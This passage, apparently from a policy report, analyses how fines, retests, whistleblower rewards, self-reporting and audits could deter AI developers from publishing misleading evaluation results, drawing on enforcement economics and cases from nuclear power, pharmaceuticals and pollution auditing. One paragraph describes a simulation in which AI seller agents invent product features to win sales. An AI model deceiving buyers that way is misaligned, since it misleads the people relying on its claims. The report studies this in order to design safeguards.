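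INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant about every two years. It keeps its ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its rating. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings. INPO is backed by a federal regulator that can close a plant. In 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO, which had criticised the plant for years, then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

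Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO's share of the improvement is uncertain, because the regulator also tightened its rules and inspections after the accident.

The chemical industry had a similar motive. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and American chemical companies adopted the Responsible Care programme four years later. But for years the programme had nothing like INPO's inspections, and King and Lenox found that its members lagged behind other companies.

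Membership still seems to have been valuable. King and Michael Barnett reported in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company tended to lower the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. If investors valued membership without checking members' conduct, companies could protect their shared reputation without behaving better. A pledge by AI developers to report honestly could likewise protect their reputations without making their reports more honest.

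AI developers also have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 to share safety research and good practice, not to inspect members' reports. Giving it that power would be harder than it was for the nuclear operators, most of which sold electricity in separate territories and lost no customers by showing a competitor how they worked. A developer that opened its test logs to rivals might reveal how it trains its models. Developers that agreed to shun another developer could also face an antitrust suit.

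Even the nuclear arrangement did not prevent misreporting. In 2001 the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wanted to postpone a shutdown for inspection, and told the regulator that earlier inspections had been more thorough than they were. The regulator let the plant run a few weeks past its deadline. In early 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The operator admitted in 2006 that its employees had knowingly misled the regulator, and agreed to pay $28 million.

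## False accusations from weak tests

In the running example so far, authorities never punish an honest developer. But any practical test that catches misleading reports will also flag some honest ones. These false positives are unfair to the developers, and they weaken deterrence, because developers gain less from being honest if honesty does not protect them from punishment. Some honest developers may respond by publishing less.

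### How many flags are false

Suppose developers publish 1,000 reports, 100 of them misleading. Examiners check them all with a test that flags 20% of the misleading reports and 5% of the honest ones. The test flags 20 misleading reports and 45 honest ones, so 69% of the flagged reports are honest. Even with a low error rate, the test produces many false flags because there are nine times as many honest reports as misleading ones.

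Flags become less reliable as misreporting becomes rarer. If only 20 of the 1,000 reports were misleading, the same test would produce 4 true flags and 49 false ones. If a penalty deterred everyone from misreporting, every flag would be false.

In 2017 John Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, searched the published data of more than 5,000 clinical trials for patterns that chance would rarely produce. The *New England Journal of Medicine* looked into 11 of its own trials that he had flagged. Ten had minor or innocent explanations, such as mislabelled statistics. The eleventh, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet, had real flaws in how researchers assigned participants to diets, and the journal retracted the article and published a corrected version. The check did not expose fraud in any of the 11 trials.

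Nobody knows how often a retest would flag an honest AI developer. The 5% figure may be too low, because testers who use different settings can get very different scores from the same model, as they did with GPT-5. A system card also contains many scores. If each of 20 honest scores had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one false flag would be 64%. Examiners could require stronger evidence before flagging a score, but they would then miss more of the misleading ones.

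### Why honesty has to be safe

Let q be the chance that an honest developer suffers the penalty, which consists of the legal penalty, F, and the reputational loss, R. A developer that misreports gains G and loses p × (F + R) on average. If it reports honestly, it still loses q × (F + R) on average. It will therefore report honestly when

G ≤ (p − q) × (F + R)

How well a penalty deters misreporting depends on how much more likely dishonest developers are to be punished than honest ones. If authorities punished both equally often, even an enormous penalty would not deter misreporting.

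The economist Ivan Png made this point in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986). Polinsky and Shavell express the same result through two error rates, the chance of letting off a guilty party and the chance of punishing an innocent one. Subtracting both from 1 gives the fraction of the penalty that deters. If examiners checked every report and every flag led to a penalty, the test above would let off 80% of misleading developers and punish 5% of honest ones. The penalty would then deter only as much as an error-free penalty 15% of its size. Raising either error rate by one percentage point reduces deterrence by the same amount.

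Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that only some mistaken convictions lower deterrence. A speed camera can misread a car's speed, which is a mistake about the act, or its number plate, which is a mistake about identity. The police might mistake a driver for a speeding stranger whether or not he speeds, so that risk gives him no reason to speed.

Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, replied with an example. If offenders have a 50% chance of paying a $50 fine, the law deters everyone who would gain less than $25 from the offense. If innocent people have a 10% chance of the same fine, obeying the law costs $5 on average, so the law deters only those who would gain less than $20. Lando argued that under mistakes about identity, offenders also run the 10% risk of being convicted of someone else's crime, which raises the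 threshold back to $25. But whenever a court convicts the wrong person, the real offender escapes. In the example, this cuts offenders' chance of conviction for their own crimes to 40%, and the threshold falls back to $20. Garoupa and Rizzolli found that Lando's conclusion holds only if mistakes about the act become rarer at exactly the right rate as mistakes about identity become more common.

The dispute hardly matters for penalties on companies, because a system card names its publisher. Mistakes will mostly be about whether a report was misleading and what the developer knew. Mistaken identity matters more if the law punishes individuals, because a court that jailed the wrong manager for a misreported score would let the manager who ordered it go free.

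*The Effect of Type 1 Error on Deterrence* (2015) adds that people who obey the law are generally less likely to face a court at all. If authorities act only after harm has occurred, and lawful conduct prevents the harm, an innocent person does not risk a false accusation. This protection is weak for AI developers. A misleading report usually causes no visible harm at first, so examiners have to check honest and misleading reports alike.

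### How much proof to require

In the running example, p is 2%. To work out q, suppose investigators wrongly prove fault against 2% of the flagged developers that were honest. The chances of examination and of a penalty after proof are 50% each, as they are for misleading reports, so

q = 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.025%

Out of 1,000 reports, authorities punish on average 2 misleading ones and about 0.2 honest ones. Deterring a developer with $200 million to gain requires F + R to be about $10.1 billion, slightly more than the $10 billion needed when q was zero. The expected cost of filing an honest report is about $2.5 million.

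A legislature could instead let a flag alone justify a penalty, without proof of fault. Authorities would then punish 5 misleading reports and 11 honest ones. F + R would need to be only about $5.3 billion, but an honest report would carry an expected cost of $67 million. Honest developers would pay about $60 billion of the $87 billion in total penalties.

One intermediate rule is to have a second, independent team repeat the test after each flag. Suppose that team confirms 60% of the true flags but only 10% of the false ones.

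| Grounds for a penalty | p | q | Misleading reports punished per 1,000 | Honest reports punished per 1,000 | Smallest F + R that deters | Expected cost of an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flag alone | 5% | 1.25% | 5 | 11 | $5.3 billion | $67 million |
| A flag confirmed by a second team | 3% | 0.125% | 3 | 1 | $7.0 billion | $8.7 million |
| A flag followed by proof of fault | 2% | 0.025% | 2 | 0.2 | $10.1 billion | $2.5 million |

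At the smallest penalty that deters, the expected cost of an honest report is

G ÷ (p ÷ q − 1)

An honest developer's expected loss depends only on G and on how many times likelier punishment is for a misleading report than for an honest one. Punishment is four times likelier for a misleading report if a flag alone is enough to trigger it, and 80 times likelier if it requires proof of fault. Checking twice as many reports with the same test would double both p and q, which would halve the necessary penalty but leave the honest developer's expected loss unchanged.

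Consistent with the table, Kaplow (2012) concludes in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* that when a penalty is below its maximum, a government should usually raise it and demand stronger evidence at the same time. Doing both can keep deterrence constant while discouraging fewer harmless acts. In the example, requiring proof of fault instead of a flag alone nearly doubles the necessary penalty but cuts the expected cost of an honest report by 96%.

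This stops working when the penalty reaches its ceiling, and stronger protection for honest developers then means that more dishonest ones misreport. If a developer faced only the EU's maximum penalty of about $2.1 billion and no reputational loss, punishing on a flag alone would deter misreporting that gains the developer up to $79 million, while requiring proof of fault would deter it only up to $41 million.

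Civil courts commonly ask whether misconduct is more likely than not. A flag alone doesn't meet that standard, since only 31% of the flagged developers in the example had misreported. When punishment requires proof of fault, about 90% of those punished had misreported. If only 20 of the 1,000 reports were misleading, that share would fall to 62%, even with equally careful investigators.

Kaplow argues that the best standard of proof should balance the harmful acts a looser standard would deter against the harmless acts it would discourage, rather than depend simply on the probability that the defendant is guilty. He adds that the risk of mistaken punishment tends to discourage more harmless activity when it falls on a small group than when many people share it. There are only a few frontier developers, and each would face that risk with every report it published, which is a reason to require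 strong evidence.

The cost of punishment is another reason to avoid false accusations. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) accept Png's result that punishing the innocent and letting off the guilty weaken deterrence equally, but point out that the first error adds the cost of a punishment while the second saves it. This matters little for fines, which mostly move money around. It matters more if a regulator withdraws a model, because that also harms customers who relied on it.

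### What better accuracy is worth

*Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) studies why reducing errors is valuable to society. When a flag alone leads to a penalty, the value depends on which error is reduced. Raising the share of misleading reports that the test flags from 20% to 24% lowers the penalty needed to deter misreporting from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. Cutting false flags from 5% to 1% lowers it by the same amount. But the expected penalty for an honest report falls to about $53 million with the first change and $11 million with the second. An evaluation budget that could buy either improvement should go toward reducing false flags.

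Large penalties make a weak test more harmful. If a flag alone triggers the penalty, every extra $1 billion of penalty adds $12.5 million to the expected cost of an honest report, compared with $250,000 if investigators must prove fault. To deter a developer with $1 billion to gain from misreporting, a legislature would have to set the penalty for a flag at about $26.7 billion. Honest developers with much less to gain would face the same penalty, at an expected cost of $333 million per report.

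Averages also understate the burden on companies that fear large losses. A developer that published ten honest reports a year would have a 12% chance of at least one wrongful penalty each year, and one $5.3 billion penalty would bankrupt a developer worth $5 billion. Polinsky and Shavell note that honest people often far outnumber offenders, so sparing them this risk can justify a much smaller fine. For AI developers, demanding more proof is a better first step than cutting the fine, since it protects honest companies without reducing the penalty for those caught misreporting. If the state has already set the fine as high as it can, it has to choose between more wrongful penalties and more missed misreporting.

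### An experiment on the two kinds of error

In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (2012), Rizzolli and Stanca tested Png's prediction in a game with 192 students in Milan. Each player could take €10 from another player. In the main version, players started with €10 and the fine for theft was €10, but thieves kept what they had taken.

When the experimenters fined every thief and nobody else, 29% of players stole. That rose to 81% when half of the thieves escaped the fine, and to 87% when every thief was fined but so were half of the honest players. In both versions with errors, stealing brought an extra €5 on average. Wrongful punishment thus removed nearly all of the deterrent effect.

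In a second study, each student made a single decision. The theft rate was 75% when half of the thieves escaped and 92% when half of the honest players were wrongly fined. Rizzolli and Stanca attributed the difference to the players' fear of losing the little money they had. An honest player with €10 who was wrongly fined ended up with nothing, while a thief who escaped ended up with €20. When the experimenters changed the starting amounts to adjust for this, the two kinds of error had about the same effect. The researchers had also suspected that punishing innocent people might weaken respect for the rule, but found no sign of it.

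This suggests that wrongful penalties weaken deterrence of developers most when they could ruin the company. The size of the effect in the experiment is a poor guide, because half of the honest players paid the penalty, whereas q is 1.25% or less in the running example. The students also had to play, while an AI developer can often opt out by running fewer tests or publishing fewer results.

### Honest developers that publish less

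Polinsky and Shavell (1998) point out in *Public Enforcement of Law* that mistaken penalties discourage people from taking part in useful activities. Economists call it a chilling effect when fear of wrongful accusation makes honest parties hold back. A developer that publishes 5 scores instead of 20 cuts its chance of at least one false flag from 64% to 23%, and one that never runs a test has no result to misreport. California's law requires summaries but sets few standards for their content, so a cautious lawyer could recommend the shortest summary that complies.

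Fear of error can also make people more careful. If a camera sometimes overstates speed, a sensible driver stays well below the limit. Lando stresses that when people can vary their level of care, mistakes about what they did may increase compliance. A developer afraid of a false flag might spend more on eliciting its model's abilities, or treat a borderline score as over the threshold. Either response would probably benefit the public.

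The risk of a false accusation can lead a developer to test more carefully or to say less, depending on whether care reduces the risk. If better testing brings a developer's scores closer to those that outsiders obtain, the developer has a reason to test better. If false flags come from arbitrary differences in settings that the developer cannot predict, it can protect itself more easily by saying less. Regulators could therefore reduce the chilling effect by publishing in advance the settings they will use in a retest.

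There is some evidence of chilling in corporate disclosure. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, studied 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005 over companies' disclosures. They found that the companies gave investors less information afterwards, with no sign that their disclosures improved, even though a 1995 law had strengthened the protection for forecasts that later prove wrong.

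The comparison with AI developers is imperfect. Companies often face such lawsuits after bad news, and a company in trouble may publish less anyway, although Rogers and Van Buskirk tried to allow for this. Some of the lawsuits were probably justified, so some of the lost information may have been misleading. The study still suggests that lawsuits over what companies publish may lead them to publish less rather than more carefully.

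Kaplow points to similar evidence from medicine. In a 2003 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 42% of Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by dropping risky procedures or avoiding complicated patients. Insurance premiums were rising sharply at the time, and the doctors had reason to exaggerate. Daniel Kessler and colleagues counted doctors instead. In 2005 they estimated a modest effect: states that limited malpractice awards had about 3% more doctors three years later than they would otherwise have had.

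### Punishment by accusation

A legislature can require proof of fault before a fine, but it cannot make customers, investors and staff wait for proof before they react. In the running example, outsiders examine half of all reports, so they flag 10% of misleading reports and 2.5% of honest ones. If every flag caused the full reputational loss and there were no fine, the loss would have to be about $2.7 billion to deter the developer. An honest report would again have an expected cost of $67 million.

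False accusations can be costly within minutes. In August 2000 a fake press release claimed that regulators were investigating Emulex, a maker of network equipment, and that the company was revising its profits. The shares lost about 60% of their value before Nasdaq halted trading, and recovered most of the loss the same day, after the company exposed the hoax. Emulex could quickly prove that it had not written the release, but a developer accused of weak elicitation would find it much harder to prove that its testers had done their best.

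In 1986 a junior researcher questioned data in a paper by the immunologist Thereza Imanishi-Kari, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore and others. Federal investigators concluded in 1994 that Imanishi-Kari had committed misconduct, based partly on a statistical analysis of the numbers in her notebooks. In 1996 an appeals board cleared her of every charge and found the statistical evidence unconvincing. Baltimore, whom the investigators never charged, had resigned as president of Rockefeller University in 1991 amid the controversy.

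Frequent false accusations also help the guilty. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, notes that when courts often convict innocent people, a criminal record is weaker evidence of guilt. Suppose customers would withdraw $8 billion of business from a developer they knew had misreported, but scale their reaction to the probability that an accusation is true. If only 31% of flags are true, a flagged developer loses about $2.5 billion. A dishonest developer can also deny the accusation more believably, because 69% of flags are false.

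Accusers also face risks. In 2021 the three behavioural scientists who run the blog Data Colada told Harvard Business School that their statistical checks suggested somebody had tampered with data in several papers co-written by Francesca Gino, a professor there. They published their evidence in 2023, after the school completed its investigation. Gino, who denies misconduct, sued the three and Harvard for $25 million. In 2024 a judge dismissed the defamation claims against the bloggers, who had disclosed the evidence behind their opinions. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025.

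The bloggers had published their evidence and won, but they still needed donations to pay for their defence. A small evaluation group that accused a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could expect an even more unequal fight. If evaluators keep quiet for fear of lawsuits, the probability of detection, p, falls. Courts therefore help to detect misreporting when they readily dismiss claims against accusers who show their evidence, while still holding careless accusers liable.

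### Separating the flag from the penalty

A regulator can respond to a flag with an inquiry and impose the penalty only if the inquiry proves fault. Suppose an inquiry costs an honest developer $2 million in legal fees and staff time. Since 2.5% of honest reports draw a flag, the expected cost of an honest report is $50,000, compared with $67 million when a flag alone triggers the penalty.

The regulator can also raise the cost of its response as the evidence grows stronger:

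1. When a test flags a report, the regulator orders the developer to preserve its logs, which costs little and stops evidence from disappearing.
2. The developer gets a short deadline to explain the gap, for example by identifying a difference in settings or model versions.
3. If the explanation is unconvincing, an independent team repeats the test.
4. If the second test confirms the gap and the model may be dangerous, the regulator can require extra safeguards while it investigates.
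5. The regulator imposes a penalty only if it proves that the developer knew or suspected that its report was misleading.

A right of reply is useful because many gaps between a developer's result and an evaluator's have ordinary explanations, such as the difference between versions that an OpenAI employee cited in the dispute over o3's mathematics score. An evaluator that asks the developer before publishing can catch such differences, and can print the reply beside its own result if they still disagree.

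The main drawback of a confidential inquiry is delay. A developer could use the time to prepare a story, and customers would go on relying on a misleading report. A two-week delay matters little for a disputed coding score, but it could matter a great deal if the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Temporary safeguards partly address this. They cost honest developers something when the flag is false, but much less than a penalty of several billion dollars.

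A confirming test helps only if the second team can make different mistakes from the first. If both teams use the same software with the same faulty setting, the second will confirm the first's false flags. In the table, the second test cuts the expected cost of an honest report from $67 million to $8.7 million because it confirms only one false flag in ten. If it confirmed every false flag, and still only 60% of the true ones, authorities would punish 3 misleading reports and 11 honest ones, which is worse than acting on a flag alone.

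### Penalties that allow for noise

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a penalty that allows for mistaken complaints. It simulates an online marketplace in which AI agents write product listings and sometimes invent features to win sales. The platform cannot check the claims and sees only complaints, some of which satisfied buyers make by mistake. If each complaint lowered a seller's rating, honest sellers would suffer too, so the penalty ignores complaints up to roughly the rate that honest sellers receive and applies only to the excess. In the simulations, this protected buyers without reducing honest sellers' sales. The penalty is also larger for highly rated sellers, on the assumption that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully.

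A regulator could apply the same idea to repeated tests. Suppose outsiders retest 40 of a developer's claims, and the regulator opens a case only if at least six are flagged. An honest developer, with a 5% chance of a flag on each claim, would reach six flags only 1.4% of the time. A developer that misled in all 40, with a 20% chance of a flag on each, would reach six 84% of the time. The dishonest developer would be about 60 times as likely to be punished as the honest one, compared with four times as likely if the regulator tested only one claim and acted on a flag.

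This calculation assumes that the tests make independent mistakes, and the allowance works best against developers that misreport habitually. A developer that misreported only the score that decided whether costly safeguards applied would rarely draw enough flags to exceed the allowance. The temptation to misreport is strongest for that kind of score, so regulators would still need to examine scores close to a threshold individually.

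In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked when a regulator with imperfect tests can keep out companies that break a rule without driving away those that follow it. In one version of their scheme, a company pays to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. The regulator sets the terms so that compliant companies expect to profit and the others expect to lose money.

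An invented example shows how this could work for misreporting. A developer pays $1.5 billion for a licence that is worth $1.6 billion if its report passes a retest and nothing if the retest flags it. An honest developer passes 95% of the time, so it expects to gain $20 million. A developer that misreports earns $200 million by doing so but passes only 80% of the time, so it expects to lose $20 million. The terms compensate honest developers in advance for the risk of a false flag, but one in 20 would still lose $1.5 billion, which a small company could not afford.

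Singh and colleagues proved that a scheme of this kind can work perfectly only if a company cannot pass by combining models that each break the rule. Suppose a rule requires at least 65% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model scores 90% for the first group and 50% for the second, and another does the reverse. Both models fail, but a company that chose between them at random for each user would average 70% for both groups and pass. The researchers warn that a checklist of tests can fail even if each test would work on its own. Regulators that use a list of dangerous capability tests would have to check for such combinations.

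Png suggested a simpler form of compensation, a subsidy for taking part. The government could pay developers $67 million for each report they publish, which would offset the expected cost of wrongful penalties when a flag alone is enough to trigger a penalty. Because dishonest developers would receive the same payment, it would not change the incentive to misreport. If every developer were honest and the whole penalty were a fine, the fines would cover the payments on average. But developers that fear large losses would still face the risk of a wrongful penalty, and few legislatures would agree to pay AI companies $67 million for each system card.

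## Raising the chance of detection: insiders, self-reporting and audits

A legislature that cannot raise the penalty far enough can raise p, the chance of punishment, instead. Suppose an auditor with access to a developer's internal records checks every report, flags 80% of the misleading ones and can prove fault in 80% of those. If a court or regulator still imposes a penalty in only half of the proven cases,

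p = 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32

The chance of punishment rises from 2% to 32%, and the penalty needed to deter the developer with $200 million to gain falls from $10 billion to $625 million. The lower penalty also helps honest developers. If the auditor flags 5% of honest reports and wrongly proves fault in 2% of those, as in the earlier example, the expected cost of an honest report falls from $2.5 million to about $310,000.

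A 2% chance of losing $10 billion costs the developer as much on average as a 32% chance of losing $625 million, so by Becker's reasoning a government that could collect $10 billion should save the auditor's salary. This reasoning doesn't apply when the government can't collect that much. The EU can fine a developer with $70 billion in turnover at most about $2.1 billion, and once the fine is at that maximum, the only way to deter larger gains is to raise p.

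The table shows what auditing a random share of reports would achieve, assuming that outsiders still catch and authorities punish 2% of the misleading reports that are not audited. The cost of $10 million per audit is an invented figure.

| Share of reports audited | p | Smallest penalty that deters a $200 million gain | Largest gain that a $2.1 billion penalty deters | Average audit cost per report |
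|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $10 billion | $42 million | $0 |
| 10% | 5% | $4 billion | $105 million | $1 million |
| 50% | 17% | $1.2 billion | $357 million | $5 million |
| All | 32% | $625 million | $672 million | $10 million |

With a $2.1 billion penalty, auditing about a quarter of reports is enough to deter the developer in the example. If one report in ten would otherwise mislead and each misleading report does an expected $1 billion of harm, auditing every report would cost $100 million for each misleading report prevented, a tenth of the harm. Deterrence is hardest for claims about internal testing, where p was 0.2% and the necessary penalty was $100 billion. An auditor with access to the test logs could raise p to about 32% there as well.

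One audit can also turn up many kinds of offence. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a police officer at the roadside, who may notice littering as well as speeding. They conclude that when one search can detect every kind of offence, a government should search hard enough to deter the most harmful offences, for which the fine is already at its maximum, and can then set lower fines for minor ones. An auditor who reads the logs will come across both omitted and invented results, so the penalty for an omission can stay small enough to preserve marginal deterrence.

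### Employees who speak up

Some employees already know where an auditor should look. In July 2024 three anonymous OpenAI employees told *The Washington Post* that the company had rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date, and one said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", according to Ayag's *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say*. Whoever was right, no outsider could have learned the schedule by retesting the model.

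Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that someone other than management exposed, employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Among the employees whose names became known, 82% said that their company had fired them, pushed them to resign or sharply changed their duties.

Financial rewards led more employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person who reports a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep up to 30% of what it recovers. Because the government pays for much of American health care, this reward is available to most health-care employees. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were rarely available. Health care may differ in other ways that make fraud easier for staff to see,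 but the gap is large. The economists also found no sign that rewards had brought more frivolous lawsuits.

Congress extended the idea to securities fraud in 2010. The SEC pays a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in a case with sanctions above $1 million, and by September 2024 it had paid more than $2 billion. The largest award, in 2023, was $279 million. *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, 2022) found that accounting fraud became less likely at the companies that the new rewards affected most.

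AI staff have weaker incentives to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against an employee who tells the attorney general, a federal agency or a manager that the developer has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who overhears that a manager ordered weak prompts may not be protected. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's whistleblower protection, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, offers a reward.

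Even a generous 30% share of SB 53's $1 million penalty would be only $300,000. A tester who expects to lose $5 million in pay and shares by speaking up, and thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a penalty will follow, would need a reward of more than $15 million. Securities law could provide that much if the misleading report also deceived investors. The developer in the example could lose about $400 million to the SEC, and the tester's share would be between $40 million and $120 million. If the report misled the public but not investors, the tester can expect no reward.

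AI companies have also discouraged staff from speaking. In June 2024, after reports that OpenAI had made departing employees sign non-disclosure agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter. According to Windows Central's *13 former and current OpenAI employees*, they asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public. SB 53 later gave some employees part of what the letter requested.

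Insiders still fear punishment. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for, in a spokesperson's words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. If other employees believe his account, they will say less to evaluators, whether or not it is true.

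The number of people who know about a misleading report matters as much as the reward. If ten employees know and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 40%. With an insider's documents, an authority might prove fault 80% of the time and impose a penalty in half of those cases. This makes p 16% and the penalty needed for deterrence $1.25 billion. If the developer lets only three people see the logs, the chance that someone reports the problem falls to 14% and p to under 6%. That secrecy is hard to maintain, though, because preparing prompts, running the tests and writing the system card usually involve more than three people in total.

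Some tips will be false, because an employee may misunderstand a test, resent a manager or want the reward. Suppose 100 of every thousand reports are misleading, and insiders flag 40% of those and 2% of the 900 honest ones. Authorities would receive 40 true tips and 18 false ones, a much better mix than the retests produced in the earlier example. If rewards tempted people to flag 10% of the honest reports, there would be 90 false tips and only 31% of all tips would be true. In the year to September 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

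A false tip does little damage if it leads only to an inquiry. At $2 million per inquiry, a 2% chance of a false tip costs an honest developer $40,000 per report on average. An employee could also gain by letting a misleading report stand for a while, because the award grows with the sanction. The SEC may reduce the award of anyone who delays unreasonably or took part in the misconduct.

### Letting a developer confess

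A developer that has misreported can also report its own violation. Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1994 how a government could encourage this with almost no loss of deterrence, and Polinsky and Shavell summarise the argument. An offender who keeps quiet expects to lose p × F, the chance of punishment times the fine. If the charge for confessing is slightly lower than that, confessing is cheaper. But the offender still pays nearly as much as before, so almost nobody who would have obeyed the law now breaks it. With a fine of $1,000 and a 10% chance of punishment, silence costs $100 on average, so a $99 charge for confessing gives the offender a reason to come forward.

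In the running example, silence has an expected cost of 2% of $10 billion, or $200 million, so a charge of $199 million for self-reporting would be low enough to make reporting the cheaper choice. The developer would then keep $1 million of its gain, which a legislature could remove by raising the penalty to $10.2 billion and the charge to $203 million. Self-reporting spares the authorities from having to find and prove the offence, and it replaces the developer's small risk of ruin with a predictable charge. The more important benefit here is that readers of the system card learn the truth while they are still relying on it.

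The offer has to expire once an investigation begins. If the developer could still pay $203 million after that, it would stay silent until then and expect to pay about $4 million. The charge must also be small when the penalty is small. Under the EU's maximum of $2.1 billion, the expected penalty for staying silent is $42 million at a p of 2%, so no developer would accept a higher charge. Under SB 53's $1 million cap, the expected penalty is $20,000, and no company would admit to deceiving the public to save that amount.

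Publicity affects the decision to confess more than any detail of the charge. A developer that keeps quiet suffers the reputational loss, R, only if it is caught, but one that confesses publicly is certain to suffer some loss. With the $2.1 billion fine and $15.75 billion reputational loss used earlier, silence has an expected cost of $357 million. Even if the authorities charge nothing, the developer will confess only if the reaction of customers, investors and staff costs it less than $357 million, about 2% of the reputational loss after an exposure. Companies that admit false accounts usually lose more than that.

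Raising the probability of detection, p, also encourages self-reporting. If an auditor raises p to 32%, the expected cost of silence is about $5.7 billion, and the developer will confess if the damage to its reputation from confessing is less than about 36% of the damage from exposure.

A regulator could instead keep the admission confidential, but readers would go on trusting a misleading report. As a compromise, the regulator could require the developer to publish a corrected system card at once but keep its own finding about intent confidential. AI companies already publish corrections of honest errors, so another correction would attract less notice than an admission of lying. The public would get accurate scores without learning which developers had lied, so rivals and insurers could not penalize those developers for lying.

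The best evidence on confession comes from cartels. In 1993 the US Department of Justice promised automatic immunity from prosecution to the first member to report a cartel before an investigation began. Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, reasoned that if the policy worked, the authorities would discover more cartels immediately after the change, as existing ones broke up, and fewer later, as companies stopped forming them. Discoveries followed that pattern. He estimated that the policy raised the chance of detecting a cartel and cut the rate at which new ones formed, each by about 60%. Nobody observes the cartels that stay hidden, so the estimates depend on his model of how cartels form and fail.

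Leniency works on cartels because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that misreports has less to fear because it has no partners outside the company who could confess. A government could recreate the fear inside the company by offering immunity to the first manager who comes forward and a reward to the first employee. Each person who knew about a misreported score would then have a reason to report it before the others did.

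Companies acting alone have mostly confessed to minor violations. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived much of the penalty for companies that find a violation through their own checks, report it promptly and fix it. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* that the typical confession concerned a small offence, such as a failure to file paperwork. Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to confess when regulators had recently inspected them. Leniency therefore seems to complement the threat of detection but not replace it. A developer offered leniency might report an omitted table but not a deliberately weak test.

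### Auditors who report what they find

The 32% in the opening example holds only if the auditor passes on what it finds. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors do. The state required polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and sent the results to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, and could replace it the following year. Competition had pushed fees so low that many would not have covered the cost of measuring properly.

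Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator from 2009 to 2011 and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
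3. Engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in their exhaust. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had typically recorded a value slightly below the limit, sometimes without measuring anything. Under the new rules, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported truthfully on the factories assigned to them while still understating pollution at the factories that paid them. The factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most.

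A captured auditor therefore does little to deter misreporting. If auditors of AI developers passed on findings at the rate Gujarat's did under the old rules, about one in eight, p would be only 3.8% and the necessary penalty $5.3 billion. With the improvement seen under the new rules, p would be roughly 26% and the penalty about $760 million. Because the experiment changed four things together, it can't show how much of the gain came from random assignment, the fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus.

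A second experiment by the same economists, on 960 Gujarat factories, shows a limit of random checks. The regulator inspected half of the factories more often and found more violations, but average pollution hardly fell. It had already been inspecting the factories it suspected most, so the extra visits went mainly to cleaner ones. An AI auditor should likewise spend most of its time on scores close to a threshold and check only a sample of the rest.

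Repeat measurements are harder to arrange for an AI model's score than for a factory's chimney emissions. An engineer can return to the factory within weeks and expect a similar reading, but two careful teams can get quite different scores from the same model. An auditor could still be judged fairly on whether it noticed a mismatch between the published score and the logs, because anyone with the same access can check that again.

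### How to pay an auditor

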